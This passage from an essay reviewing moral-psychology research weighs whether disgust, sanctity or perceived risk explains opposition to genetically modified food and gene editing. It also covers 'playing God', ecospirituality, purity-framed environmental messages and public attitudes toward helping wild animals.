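However, these links shrink when perceived risk is taken into account. The researchers asked how strongly people supported five legal restrictions, such as a ban on sales. Support correlated with disgust at the food at 0.36 and with general disgust sensitivity at 0.21. When the researchers held perceived risks, perceived benefits and trust in institutions constant, the coefficients fell to 0.12 for disgust and 0.06 for disgust sensitivity. The coefficient for perceived risk was above 0.5 in both analyses. Both disgust measures still predicted support after the researchers also adjusted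 for politics, religion and other personal characteristics, though disgust sensitivity barely did.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that people oppose modified food because they think it does harm, as dyadic morality predicts. Perceived risk predicted support for restrictions even among the absolutists, with a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.41 among non-absolutists. People who truly didn't care about consequences should show no such relationship. Among absolutists, disgust had no significant effect once Gray and Schein controlled for risk and anger, and they calculated that harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation as disgust.

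That figure exaggerates the difference. Gray and Schein got it by squaring coefficients, which gives misleading results when the predictors are correlated, as risk and disgust are. In their published reply, the original researchers used a method that divides the shared variation between the predictors. Across the whole sample, risk accounted for 30 percent of the variation and disgust for 8 percent, so risk mattered about four times as much. The researchers also showed that among opponents of the technology, disgust predicted who was an absolutist better than risk did. Gray and Schein had conceded this, but thought it showed only how people describe themselves.

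The two teams also mean different things by absolutism. Gray and Schein take it to mean that a person's judgment has nothing to do with harm. For the original researchers, it means refusing to make trade-offs, which someone can do because the harm seems so terrible. In Gray and Schein's own example, nearly everyone would ban child prostitution whatever its benefits and also thinks it harms children.

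The second definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it makes absolutism weaker evidence for sanctity, because people can also be absolutist about harm. Gray and Schein also raise the good objection that the question requires people to suppose the technology has great benefits and minor risks, which opponents don't believe. The story of Julie and Mark had the same flaw, since participants couldn't believe that the incest had done no harm.

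*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, a later article in the same journal, sides with the critics, arguing that ordinary people oppose these foods because they consider them unsafe and of doubtful value. But people may see risk because they already dislike the technology. They often judge danger by their feelings, especially when they know little about the subject. As in the mediation studies by Schein and colleagues, asking about everything in one sitting can't show whether the dislike or the perceived risk came first.

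### What people mean by "disgusting"

In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) suspected that people were using "disgusting" loosely, as in the research on incest, and sometimes meant only that something annoyed or frightened them. Scott and colleagues used a disgust questionnaire that is even vaguer, because on some items respondents report only whether something would bother or upset them.

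Royzman and colleagues therefore asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania about seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog poop or seeing mold on old leftovers. In one session, the students rated how disgusting each event was. In another, three weeks earlier or later, they rated specific reactions to the same events, including nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which the researchers treated as disgust proper. Three weeks after the second session, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the students said how much they agreed with banning genetically modified food whatever its benefits and risks.

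| Reaction to the unpleasant events | Correlation with absolutist opposition to modified food |
|---|---|
| Calling them "disgusting" | 0.25 |
| Feeling creeped out | 0.25 |
| Crawling skin, or wanting to shake something off | 0.18 |
| Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite | 0.03 |
| Wanting to run away | 0.00 |
| Wanting to reprimand someone | −0.04 |

The students who called more things disgusting were again more opposed to modified food, so the original finding held after a delay of weeks and with a different questionnaire. But the students who felt nauseated most easily were no more opposed than anyone else. Royzman and colleagues concluded that the relevant emotion is a kind of fear, the unease people feel when they can't tell whether something is a threat. When they asked 42 of the students what "creeped out" meant, most connected it with nervousness about a possible danger, not with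 feeling sickened. Calling more things disgusting was also associated with absolutist opposition to stem-cell research, and perhaps to nuclear power, neither of which involves food.

The evidence that opposition reflects fear is weaker than the evidence that it does not reflect nausea. Feeling "creeped out" was measured with a single item, and wanting to run away, another intended sign of fear, was unrelated to opposition. If "disgusting" were only a loose word for being creeped out, then among students who were equally creeped out, finding the events more disgusting should have little relation to opposition. The published correlations imply that the correlation between "disgusting" and opposition falls from 0.25 to about 0.16 when creepiness is held constant, and that the correlation between creepiness and opposition falls by the same amount when "disgusting" is held constant. With so few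 students, the remaining correlations could be due to chance, but the figures give no reason to think that either word accounts for the other's link with opposition.

In *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, Inbar and Scott (2018) replied that the finer-grained scale was theoretically and statistically questionable. They objected, among other things, that nausea and gagging aren't essential to disgust as researchers now understand it, and are an especially poor fit for an event like touching a bloody cut. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) answered that most of the field does define disgust by the mouth and stomach. They quoted Rozin, who co-wrote the original survey and had described disgust as revulsion at the thought of taking something offensive into the mouth.

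Both teams also asked people directly how modified food makes them feel. Inbar and Scott found more disgust than fear, while Cusimano and colleagues found mostly worry and suspicion and almost no disgust. Wording probably explains much of this difference, since many people may be willing to call a modified apple disgusting even though few gag at the thought of one.

The dispute matters for Moral Foundations Theory because the theory derives sanctity from disgust at sources of infection. In Royzman's study, purity scores were the best predictor of absolutist opposition to modified food (0.35), but they had no significant relationship with nausea and gagging. Purity scores may therefore predict this opposition for reasons unrelated to nausea. One obvious reason is that the purity scale includes an item about unnatural acts.

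Conservatives score higher on purity, but Scott and colleagues found no relationship between political orientation and support for restricting genetically modified food. They suggest that conservatives care more about sexual purity, but that the left and right both value nature, the left because they feel connected to it and the right because they see it as God's creation. If so, concern about nature can vary independently of concern about sexual purity, which supports Gray's complaint that "purity" covers several different things.

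### Reasons in people's own words

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people for their reasons without suggesting any. In *Understanding Moral Narratives as Drivers of Polarization about Genetically Engineered Crops*, Waldhof and Fritsche (2023) did this with 619 German adults in 2019. When they had to choose, 67 percent said they opposed genetically engineering plants for food. They then wrote down up to three reasons, and the researchers assigned each reason to a moral foundation.

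Of the 780 reasons opponents gave, 45 percent fell under care and 39 percent under sanctity. Supporters most often gave reasons the researchers classed as loyalty, such as progress or benefits to society. These results look like good evidence that sanctity is a major source of opposition, although not the largest.

However, the share of opponents' reasons that fall under sanctity depends on the coding. Waldhof and Fritsche counted anything about environmental protection, biodiversity or sustainability as sanctity, so an opponent's fear of resistant pests and a supporter's hope for fewer pesticides both counted. This is partly why 29 percent of supporters' reasons were also coded as sanctity. Someone can worry about damage to the environment without regarding nature as sacred. If we leave out reasons about damage to nature, chemical contamination and climate, the opponents' share drops from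 39 to 29 percent.

Most of what remains is about naturalness. Opponents said 89 times that engineered plants were unnatural and 57 times that the technology tampered with nature, together 19 percent of their reasons. They mentioned damage to health 179 times and the riskiness of the technology 111 times, but disgust only ten times and fear thirteen. This shows that few Germans considered disgust a reason in itself, though they may still have felt such emotions, since people who are asked for reasons may not think to name an emotion.

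Waldhof and Fritsche also asked participants what they pictured when they thought about genetic engineering. Opponents described more negative scenes than supporters, but both groups pictured plants that were strange, artificial or oversized. Supporters also see the technology as a departure from what is normal, but they don't conclude that it is wrong.

### Five uses of gene editing

In 2019, researchers surveyed 3,698 people in Canada, the United States, Germany, Italy and Austria to find out whether people's views of gene editing depend on its purpose. Each participant read a brief description of one use and rated how right or wrong it was. Three uses protected an organism from disease: HIV in humans, mildew in wheat, and a virus that infects pigs. The other two altered cattle, either to produce allergen-free milk or to grow more muscle.

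The order of approval was the same in all five countries. People considered HIV resistance in humans the most acceptable, followed by resistant wheat, resistant pigs, allergen-free milk and, last, more muscular cattle. Americans and Italians were generally more favorable than Germans and Austrians.

The approval of HIV resistance surprised the researchers, who had expected many people to reject it. A year earlier, scientists around the world had condemned a Chinese team for editing a gene connected with HIV resistance in human embryos. The researchers suspected that participants had pictured an adult patient, so they gave some of the Canadians a version specifying that the editing took place in an embryo, but this made no significant difference.

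Perceived purpose explains only part of the ranking. Eighty-six percent of those who read about HIV thought the purpose was to improve human health, while 78 percent of those who read about muscular cattle thought it was to increase company profits. But most people also thought allergen-free milk was meant to improve health, and they still approved of it less than of resistant wheat and pigs, for which they most often chose profit as the purpose. Participants may not have considered an allergy serious enough to justify altering a cow.

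The researchers measured perceived risks, perceived benefits and "tampering with nature," using six statements about interfering with the natural order for the third measure. They then used these measures and participants' verdicts on gene editing to sort participants into four groups, from strong supporters to opponents. Opponents thought gene editing was risky, had few benefits and tampered with nature. Because those answers were used to decide who counted as an opponent, this result can't show which of the beliefs produced the opposition.

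Strong supporters of gene editing had the lowest sanctity scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, were less likely to be religious or female than the sample as a whole, and were the most likely to have heard of gene editing. Opponents had the highest sanctity scores, but they also scored highest on care and fairness, the only other foundations the researchers measured. People who moralize more, whichever the foundation, seem more likely to oppose gene editing.

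Participants also answered an absolutist question much like Scott's. The absolutist answer was given by 84 percent of opponents, 30 percent of the neutral group, 14.5 percent of mild supporters and 2 percent of strong supporters. The mild supporters, on average, thought that the use they had read about was right. Someone who approves of a practice can hardly want it banned whatever its benefits, so some people must have answered carelessly or taken the statement as a general call for caution. This supports Gray and Schein's doubts about taking such answers literally.

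### Disgust that favors gene editing

If disgust at contamination makes people oppose altered genes, people who are easily disgusted by germs should oppose editing the genes of humans as well as crops. Halstead and Lewis tested this prediction in *Understanding Opposition to Human Gene Editing*, a registered report, which is a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers collect any data. They asked 347 British adults about editing the genes of adults and embryos to prevent mental and physical illness or to improve strength, intelligence, lifespan and looks.

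The answers fell into two clusters, one for treating disease and one for enhancement. They differed little between editing an adult's genes and editing an embryo's. On a scale of opposition from 1 to 4, participants averaged 1.86 for treatment and 2.85 for enhancement. The table shows how opposition to each technology correlated with disgust at germs and with trust in scientists.

| Opposition to | Disgust at germs | Trust in scientists |
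|---|---|---|
| Gene editing to treat disease | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Gene editing for enhancement | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Genetically modified crops | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Cultured meat | 0.12 | −0.25 |
| Vaccination | 0.05 | −0.31 |

People who were more easily disgusted were more opposed to modified crops, as in the American research, but less opposed to editing human genes. Both relationships held after Halstead and Lewis adjusted for age, sex, education, trust in scientists and several other traits. The findings suggest that participants saw gene editing as a way to remove disease or imperfection rather than as a contaminant. People who hate germs would welcome a technology that protects them from illness.

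This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after the prediction had failed, and the effects are small. Disgust at germs accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in attitudes to treatment and about 2 percent in attitudes to crops. The study also measured disgust by asking how disgusting people found various things, so Royzman's objection applies here too.

Opposition to modified crops correlated at only 0.14 with opposition to editing human genes for treatment, and at 0.06 with opposition to editing them for enhancement. If people had a general objection to interfering with nature, those who opposed one should usually have opposed the others. Royzman's students did tend to oppose modified food, nuclear power and stem-cell research together, but the three statements they answered used the same absolutist wording, and some students may have been reacting to that. In the British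 sample, opposition to modified crops correlated much more strongly with opposition to cultured meat, at 0.58. Perhaps people have one attitude to unfamiliar food and another to medicine, and genes matter less to either than researchers have assumed.

### Aversion to playing God

Critics of biotechnology often accuse scientists of playing God. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) examines what people mean by this and whether it predicts their moral judgments. It defines playing God as taking on the role of a higher power to intervene in natural or human affairs.

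In the first study, 82 Americans rated how far 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. Procedures that seemed more like playing God tended to be rated less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.50 between the average ratings. Because the two groups were separate, nobody could have adjusted one answer to match the other. In a second study, the same people answered both questions about four issues. The more they saw an issue as playing God, the less they tended to approve of it. This correlation was strongest for genetically modified organisms (−0.45) and childhood vaccination (−0.43), and weaker for military drones (−0.25) and technologies that contribute to climate change (−0.17).

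The researchers then wrote a seven-item scale to measure how averse a person is to playing God. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as that playing God is morally wrong, that decisions about life and death are better left to God, and that a non-human authority should govern some domains. The answers are highly consistent with each other, which suggests that the items measure one attitude.

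This aversion to playing God overlaps with the belief that people shouldn't tamper with nature, but people can see an act as one and not the other. In a pilot study, participants thought that emitting carbon monoxide while driving was tampering with nature but not playing God. They thought that airline executives who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature. Tampering is about what someone interferes with, while playing God is about whether they have the standing to do it. A person who dislikes playing God might therefore accept changes to a wild plant that a person who dislikes tampering would object to, as long as no one claims a power that humans shouldn't have.

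People who scored higher on the scale wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation (β = −0.30), but not to most other government agencies. They also gave slightly less of a small bonus to stem-cell research. In another study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities fighting vitamin A deficiency, one of which was developing golden rice, which is modified to supply the vitamin. Although Waytz and Young told them that golden rice was the better solution and had the support of Nobel laureates, people who were more averse to playing God gave relatively more to the other charity. The effect was small (β = −0.13), and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included politics, religiosity and belief in God.

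People are more likely to see a medical procedure as playing God when it is new. In one experiment, participants read about an established way of manipulating cells in the human body and a new way that reduced its known risks. They thought the new one involved more playing God and was slightly less acceptable, rating it 5.08 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.26 for the established one. But they preferred a new way of sentencing drug offenders to an old one. The new medical procedure could still have unknown risks, and people may worry more about these in medicine than in sentencing.

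In the last study, people who had first described a time when they or someone else played God rated scientific procedures as more acceptable than people who had described cooking a meal (about 4.05 versus 3.82). This is the only experiment that tried to change the attitude. Waytz and Young excluded anyone who couldn't think of an example, which removed far more people from the groups asked to write about playing God. They report that this imbalance doesn't account for the result.

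"Playing God" is a criticism as well as a description, as the price-fixing executives show. Agreeing that it is morally wrong may just mean agreeing that people shouldn't overstep their bounds, and someone who already disapproves of a procedure will readily call it playing God. The phrase has the same problem as "taints the soul" in the research on suicide. The funding and donation studies are more convincing because people's responses to general statements, which mention no particular technology, predict what they do with money.

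### Risk, distrust and the belief that natural is better

Perceived risk is the best-supported explanation for opposition to modified food. It was the best predictor of support for restrictions in the American survey, and the Germans mentioned health and risk more often than anything else. But perceived risk does not explain why people who know little about the technology consider it so risky, even though scientific reviews have found modified crops no more dangerous than conventional ones.

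Distrust may be part of the answer. People who can't evaluate the science have to rely on those who can, and in the British study trust in scientists predicted attitudes to crops about twice as strongly as disgust did. In the American survey, trust had no effect on support for restrictions once perceived risk was held constant. The two results are compatible, because people who distrust the experts will tend to think the food is dangerous, so adjusting for perceived danger removes the effect of trust. The surveys also asked about trust in different groups. The American one included agricultural companies, which people may distrust for reasons unrelated to their science.

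Distrust may also explain an unexpected result in the American survey. For three of the four foods, people felt more disgusted when the person in the story didn't know the food was modified. Scott and colleagues suspect that participants were reacting to a company's deception. But distrust of companies can't explain all opposition, since critics have also fought golden rice, which nonprofit organizations developed to help poor farmers.

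People may also infer risk from unnaturalness. If someone believes natural things are generally safe, they can judge a modified tomato dangerous without knowing anything about genes. This belief resembles a sanctity intuition because both lead people to object that the tomato is unnatural. But someone who treats naturalness as a sign of safety should stop objecting once convinced that the tomato is harmless, while someone who values naturalness for its own sake should still object.

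Some people value naturalness for its own sake. Waytz and Young cite research in which people preferred natural products to chemically identical man-made ones. Identical chemicals carry identical risks, so safety concerns would not explain this preference unless participants doubted that the products were the same. Gene editing raises the same question because it can produce a change that could also have arisen by natural mutation. People have reason to consider such a plant unnatural only if they judge it by how it came about rather than by the result.

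### Why HIV resistance is awkward for sanctity

People in five countries considered editing human genes the most acceptable of the five uses, and the British participants supported gene editing to prevent disease but tended to oppose it for enhancement. A pure sanctity account predicts that people will condemn editing human genes the most, because the theory compares the body to a temple and the original concern was keeping foreign substances out of it. A strict contamination rule would also treat both purposes alike, since a good reason for touching something polluted doesn't make it cleaner.

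The belief that natural means safe doesn't predict this result by itself either, but it is easier to reconcile with it. HIV, mildew and pig viruses are natural, but nobody thinks they are safe, so in these cases people have less reason to assume that leaving nature alone is the cautious choice. Perceived benefit is an even simpler explanation for the top of the ranking, because preventing HIV does more good than producing a more muscular cow.

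A defender of the theory could answer that disease itself degrades the body, and curing it restores the body to its proper state. That answer fits the British finding that easily disgusted people favored gene editing. But sanctity would then explain both support for altering genes and opposition to it. To test the theory, its defenders would have to specify in advance which alterations people will see as cleansing and which as defiling.

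They could also say, more modestly, that sanctity is one concern among several and that care for people at risk of HIV outweighs it. Moral Foundations Theory has always allowed for such conflicts. This would explain why some people approve of a use of gene editing but remain uneasy about it. It is harder to reconcile with absolutist opposition, in which people refuse to trade the concern for any benefit, however large.

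The descriptions in the five-country survey were also short and favorable. They left out unintended mutations and the fact that changes to an embryo can pass to later generations. Participants might have been less approving if they had read about these problems, but if mentioning mutations lowered approval, that would be further evidence that risk is important.

The survey can't isolate an objection to the alteration itself, because the five uses differed in species, purpose and benefit. Waytz and Young propose comparing a chemical change that people make in an organism with one that arises by chance. For example, researchers could describe two pigs with the same mutation and resistance to a virus, one edited in a laboratory and the other born that way. If people who believed both pigs were equally safe and healthy still thought it wrong to edit the first, perceived risk could not explain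 their objection.

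## Helping wild animals by changing nature

Gene editing might protect wild animals, not just farm pigs, from disease. Wild animals also starve, carry parasites, get injured and are killed by predators. Many species have large numbers of offspring, but in a stable population only two per pair, on average, survive to reproduce. The others die young, often from hunger or predation. *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* (Sleegers, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Oscar Horta's conclusion that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness.

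People already help some wild animals with food, shelter and veterinary care. Some philosophers want to go further, for example by using CRISPR to spread helpful traits through wild populations. Others find the idea of preventing predation so absurd that they have used it to argue against giving individual wild animals any moral consideration.

Anyone who wants less suffering would seem to have a reason to welcome changes to nature that helped wild animals. Yet many people want nature left as it is. They may regard nature as sacred, but they may also think that wild animals are already happy, or doubt that people can help them.

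### Awe as the reverse of disgust

The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Beauty-Driven Morality*, connects the wish to leave nature alone with sanctity. When Tomasik talked about the suffering of wild animals with a man in a waiting room, the man replied that suffering isn't really bad, and that people should keep nature as it is because it is so beautifully complex. Several of Tomasik's close friends had reacted the same way.

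Tomasik calls this the reverse side of disgust-driven morality. Someone who feels revulsion at harmless incest may come to believe it is absolutely wrong. Similarly, someone who feels awe at the intricate balance of an ecosystem may conclude that this is how the world should be. They would then see replacing the ecosystem with something tamer as a moral loss, even if far fewer animals suffered. Tomasik suspects that this kind of morality appeals especially to liberals.

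In the essay, Tomasik imagines an exchange between two moralists. The moralist of care says that beauty is just a reaction in the observer, and that morality is about improving the experiences of other beings. The moralist of beauty replies that this higher beauty is important enough to be worth the suffering of many beings. Tomasik sides with care but admits that compassion is also a feeling that people treat as a guide to how the world should be. He illustrates this with a hypothetical agent that wants only to make paperclips and considers both care and beauty petty concerns. He attributes the disagreement to differences in how brains are wired.

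People who base their morality on care therefore can't win the argument by pointing out that awe is only a reaction, because compassion is one too. Tomasik instead appeals to the concern for suffering that people who love nature's beauty usually also have. An ecosystem that seems harmonious from a distance may not seem so to someone picturing a gazelle that is still conscious while a predator tears out its intestines. This image could well change someone's mind, but it works by arousing a competing feeling and doesn't show which feeling is the better guide.

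Beauty and sanctity can also lead to different verdicts. Tomasik defines beauty-driven morality as judging outcomes by how sublime and complex they seem. Suppose people could build an ecosystem as magnificent as a rainforest but with much less suffering. Someone who cared only about beauty would have no objection, while someone who thought nature was sacred might still object to people remaking it.

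### Refusing to put a price on nature

Tomasik's idea came from conversations, but psychologists have since measured something close to it. In *Ecospirituality*, Billet, Baimel and colleagues surveyed 8,795 people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Singapore. They define ecospirituality as seeing spiritual qualities in nature and experiencing them. Four of the eight items on their scale are about nature's spiritual qualities, such as whether there is sacredness in nature, and the other four are about experiences such as awe and being overcome by nature's beauty.

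Scores on the two halves of the scale correlated at about 0.5, so people who feel awe in nature also tend to call it spiritual, as Tomasik's account predicts. Many people do only one of the two, however. Atheists scored very low on general spirituality but averaged 4.89 out of 7 on ecospirituality. Ecospirituality scores, unlike purity scores, were largely unrelated to political orientation.

To find out whether people treat nature as a protected value, the researchers described planned projects to Americans and Canadians, such as a highway into a national park or an airport on marshland. Participants said how much public revenue, or how large a cut in their own taxes, would persuade them to endorse each project. They could also say they would never consider the trade-off. Across four opportunities, 43 percent named a price every time and 28 percent refused every time.

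The model predicted that people low in ecospirituality would refuse 30 percent of the trade-offs and people high in it 48 percent, holding politics, religion, environmentalist identity and other traits constant. But in the Canadian sample, ecospirituality no longer predicted refusal once the researchers also adjusted for attitudes to preserving and using nature. A sense of the sacred may lead people to those attitudes or merely be correlated with them.

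More ecospiritual people were also more likely to agree with a set of statements, including one that a project doing a tenth of the damage would be equally wrong. This fits the contamination rule. However, after adjustment for other traits, they were slightly less willing than others to give up income to have a project canceled (β = −0.08).

All these projects would destroy part of nature for money. Someone who refuses to let a company clear a forest might still let veterinarians vaccinate the foxes in it. Another of the studies is a little closer to the question of natural suffering. In it, 1,375 people in Singapore rated how far photographs showed something wrong, unfair, disgusting and so on. Some photographs showed damage caused by people, such as an oil spill, and others showed damage caused by nature, such as a flood.

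The more ecospiritual people were, the more inclined they were to see the natural damage as wrong. The correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the damage caused by people. This does not support the idea that people who revere nature consider its harms beyond criticism. People who scored higher on a standard scale of environmental attitudes judged the natural damage slightly less harshly (−0.06). The photographs showed storms and landslides rather than starving animals, and Billet and colleagues speculate that ecospiritual people may blame human behavior for natural disasters.

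Reverence can even make people less worried about nature. Billet and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sonya Sachdeva in which people who considered the Ganges sacred saw less pollution in it because they believed it purifies itself.

A better example of people condemning an alteration to nature involves the bolts that climbers drilled into Cerro Torre, a granite peak in Patagonia. In *Liberals Condemn Sacrilege Too*, Frimer, Tell and Haidt (2015) called this a "harmless desecration" but found that liberals condemned it. According to the blog Experimental Theology (2016), the study shows that liberals and conservatives both have a sense of the sacred but apply it to different things.

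A mountain can't suffer, so harm to the mountain doesn't easily explain why people object to the bolts. A defender of dyadic morality could still name later climbers as victims, since they lose the chance to climb an unaltered peak. The bolts were also there to help climbers, and people who object to altering a mountain for sport might feel differently about altering a habitat to spare animals pain.

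### Harm and purity as reasons to protect nature

*Hindering Harm and Preserving Purity* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2015) distinguishes two moral reasons for protecting the environment. People concerned about harm look for victims, such as future generations or animals. Children even describe trees as suffering when chopped down. People concerned about purity regard nature as sacred and may want to protect it regardless of the tradeoffs, so they can object to damage to an ecosystem without identifying an individual victim.

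In an earlier experiment by Rottman and Kelemen, 7-year-olds heard about strange actions on an alien planet, such as filling a forest with cotton balls. Children who were told that the actions were unnatural or disgusting quickly came to think the actions were wrong. Ideas about purity may therefore be enough to make an act seem wrong, though children may also take the word "disgusting" as a sign that the adult disapproves.

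Concern about harm and concern about purity are both reasons to prevent an oil spill, but they can conflict when the cause of suffering is natural. A person might want to treat a sick herd to reduce harm, yet object to the treatment on grounds of purity, if purity means keeping nature in its original state.

But a high purity score doesn't mean that a person wants to keep nature pure. Rottman and colleagues describe Christians who believe that people should preserve the earth as God created it, and others who believe that God gave people dominion over the earth to develop it like a garden, and gardeners remove pests. Rottman and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Spassena Koleva and colleagues in which people with higher purity scores tended to oppose measures against climate change, even after adjustment for political conservatism.

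The best-known attempt to use purity to win support for conservation is *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013). Feinberg and Willer analyzed 51 environmental videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces and found that both appealed most to harm and least to purity. They suspected that conservatives were unmoved because nobody was addressing their moral concerns.

To test this, they randomly assigned 308 Americans to read one of three texts. One described the harm people were doing to the environment, another described how contaminated it had become and urged people to purify it, and the third was about the history of neckties. Conservatives expressed stronger pro-environmental attitudes after the purity message than after either of the other texts. Liberals' attitudes barely differed between texts, and the two groups did not differ significantly after the purity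 message. The purity message also disgusted conservatives more than the harm message did, and their disgust partly accounted for the effect.

However, the participants were mostly liberal. The estimates for "conservatives" describe people one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant, or about 4.4 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The messages also came with different pictures. The harm message showed tree stumps and a dead reef, while the purity message showed smog and a person drinking contaminated water, which is an obvious threat to health.

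Later studies have given mixed results:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2023) | 705 Americans | A purity message did not narrow the political gap |
| *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) | 699 Turkish speakers | A sanctity message strengthened conservatives' environmental attitudes |
| Voelkel and colleagues (2026) | 13,544 Americans | Ten climate messages persuaded people of both parties about equally |

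Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, compared messages about purity, loyalty and authority with a plain environmental message. None of the three narrowed the gap between conservatives' and liberals' intentions to conserve. Given the confidence interval, the purity message could still have closed about half of the gap, but not all of it. The study measured people's intentions and whether they wanted more information, so it doesn't directly contradict Feinberg and Willer's finding about attitudes.

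*Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) is closer to the original because it compared a message about care with one about sanctity and measured attitudes. Only the sanctity message changed conservatives' attitudes, but both increased donations.

Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tested the broader idea of appealing to conservative values. They repeated *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a 2016 study by Wolsko and colleagues with a message that asked Americans to take pride in doing their civic duty to the land. In two new studies, such appeals did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together.

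In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), a team that included Feinberg, tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The effects were similar across parties, which counts against the theory that a message works best when it matches the audience's politics. On this evidence, purity messages may have some effect on conservatives in some places but are unlikely to close the political gap in the United States.

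### What people think about helping wild animals

Messages about pollution are meant to get people to undo what humans have done to nature, whereas Sleegers and colleagues asked about suffering that humans didn't cause. In four preregistered studies with 2,866 people, they developed the Attitudes towards Wild Animal Welfare scale. Its 16 statements measure caring about wild animals, support for intervening in nature, an idyllic view of life in the wild, and the belief that intervention is ineffective, with four statements for each.

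In the last study, 830 people in Britain rated the statements from 1 to 7. Caring averaged 5.38, the idyllic view 5.05, support for intervention 4.32, and the belief that intervention is ineffective 3.72. According to Faunalytics' *Understanding People's Attitudes Towards Wild Animal Welfare*, 90 percent agreed that they care about wild animals in pain whether the cause is human or natural. People who cared more also supported intervention more, with a correlation of 0.53.

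Their support depended heavily on the kind of help. The table shows the average support for seven measures and its correlation with three of the subscales.

| Measure | Average support | Caring | Idyllic view | Ineffectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help in natural disasters | 6.39 | 0.49 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Monitor and rescue | 6.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| Vaccinate and heal | 5.65 | 0.46 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
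| Provide for basic needs | 5.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Conduct research | 4.51 | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Control fertility | 4.02 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Genetic manipulation | 2.64 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.18 |

People strongly supported measures that help wild animals without changing the animals themselves. They were much less favorable to controlling fertility and altering genes, and caring about wild animals made no difference to their support for either. Compassion seems to lead people to want to help animals, but not by changing their biology.

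Researchers have also tried to persuade people. Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* summarizes a study in which 1,371 American volunteers answered the same three questions before and after reading a paragraph in favor of helping wild animals. One question asked whether humanity should reduce wild animals' suffering even if this significantly changed ecosystems. The others asked about redesigning habitats, even if this meant losing some species, and about removing or reducing predators.

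Support for the two specific proposals started low and rose by about 5 percent after the paragraph that mentioned "intervention" and by about 10 percent after the paragraphs that mentioned active participation or stewardship. Support on the general question started higher but fell by nearly 20 percent after the "intervention" paragraph and by less than 10 percent after the other two.

The wording therefore seems to matter, perhaps because "intervention" suggests interfering from outside while "stewardship" suggests a role that people already have. But the questions may also explain part of the fall. When participants first agreed to "significant changes," they may not have been thinking about eliminating species. By the second time they were asked, they had read two questions that proposed it.

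Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes towards helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020) reports answers from 111 scholars and 226 students in the life sciences about three possible research projects: vaccinating wild animals, reducing the harms they suffer in cities, and helping them in severe weather. Depending on the question, between about 60 and more than 90 percent of the answers were favorable. Respondents expected lack of funding to be a bigger obstacle than objections to intervening in nature.

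Animal Ethics, which campaigns for helping wild animals, had emailed 3,905 invitations to scholars, so fewer than 3 percent replied. Those who did were probably more sympathetic than most, so the differences between projects are more informative than the overall level of support. Objections such as not wanting to intervene in nature were least common for the project in cities and most common for the one on severe weather. We would expect this if people want to protect untouched nature, since cities have little of it left, but also if they feel responsible for harms that humans cause.

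### Sanctity and its rivals

Most of the British respondents held an idyllic view of nature, in which wild animals live pleasant lives. Those who held it more strongly cared slightly more about wild animals (a correlation of 0.19) and were slightly more supportive of intervention (0.18). Advocates for wild animals often blame indifference on this view, since people who hold it should see little need to help, but as things stand the evidence is against that explanation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that suffering may stand out more, or seem easier to fix, to people who think it is rare. They also accept that the statements they used to measure the idyllic view may not have captured it properly.

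Doubt about whether intervention works is a better predictor of support. People who thought intervention was ineffective were less supportive of it in general, with a correlation of −0.35, which accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in support. For genetic manipulation, the correlation was −0.18, which accounts for only about 3 percent.

Concern about consequences may still explain much of the opposition to genetic manipulation. Three of the four statements about ineffectiveness say that people can't do much to help wild animals, and only one says that the results are unpredictable. Someone may believe that altered genes would spread through a population as planned and still fear what would happen to the ecosystem. The researchers didn't ask people for their reasons, but Faunalytics' account of the survey mentions the scale of an intervention and its later effects as likely reasons.

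Sanctity could explain why people accept rescue but reject genetic manipulation, because pulling a deer out of a flood doesn't change what a deer is. Aversion to playing God could also explain this. But people strongly supported vaccinating wild animals, which puts a man-made substance into their bodies. A strict contamination rule predicts that people would dislike this. A defender of sanctity could say that the disease is the real contaminant, but that reply has the same weakness as it had for HIV resistance.

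The third study in the series provides the most suggestive evidence that sanctity intuitions play a role. People with stronger environmentalist attitudes cared more about wild animals but were less supportive of intervening to help them. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that they may object to interfering with a natural state. But environmentalists also tend to believe that ecosystems are fragile, so they may oppose intervention because they fear side effects. The researchers also dropped the environmentalism scale from the final study because it measured attitudes poorly.

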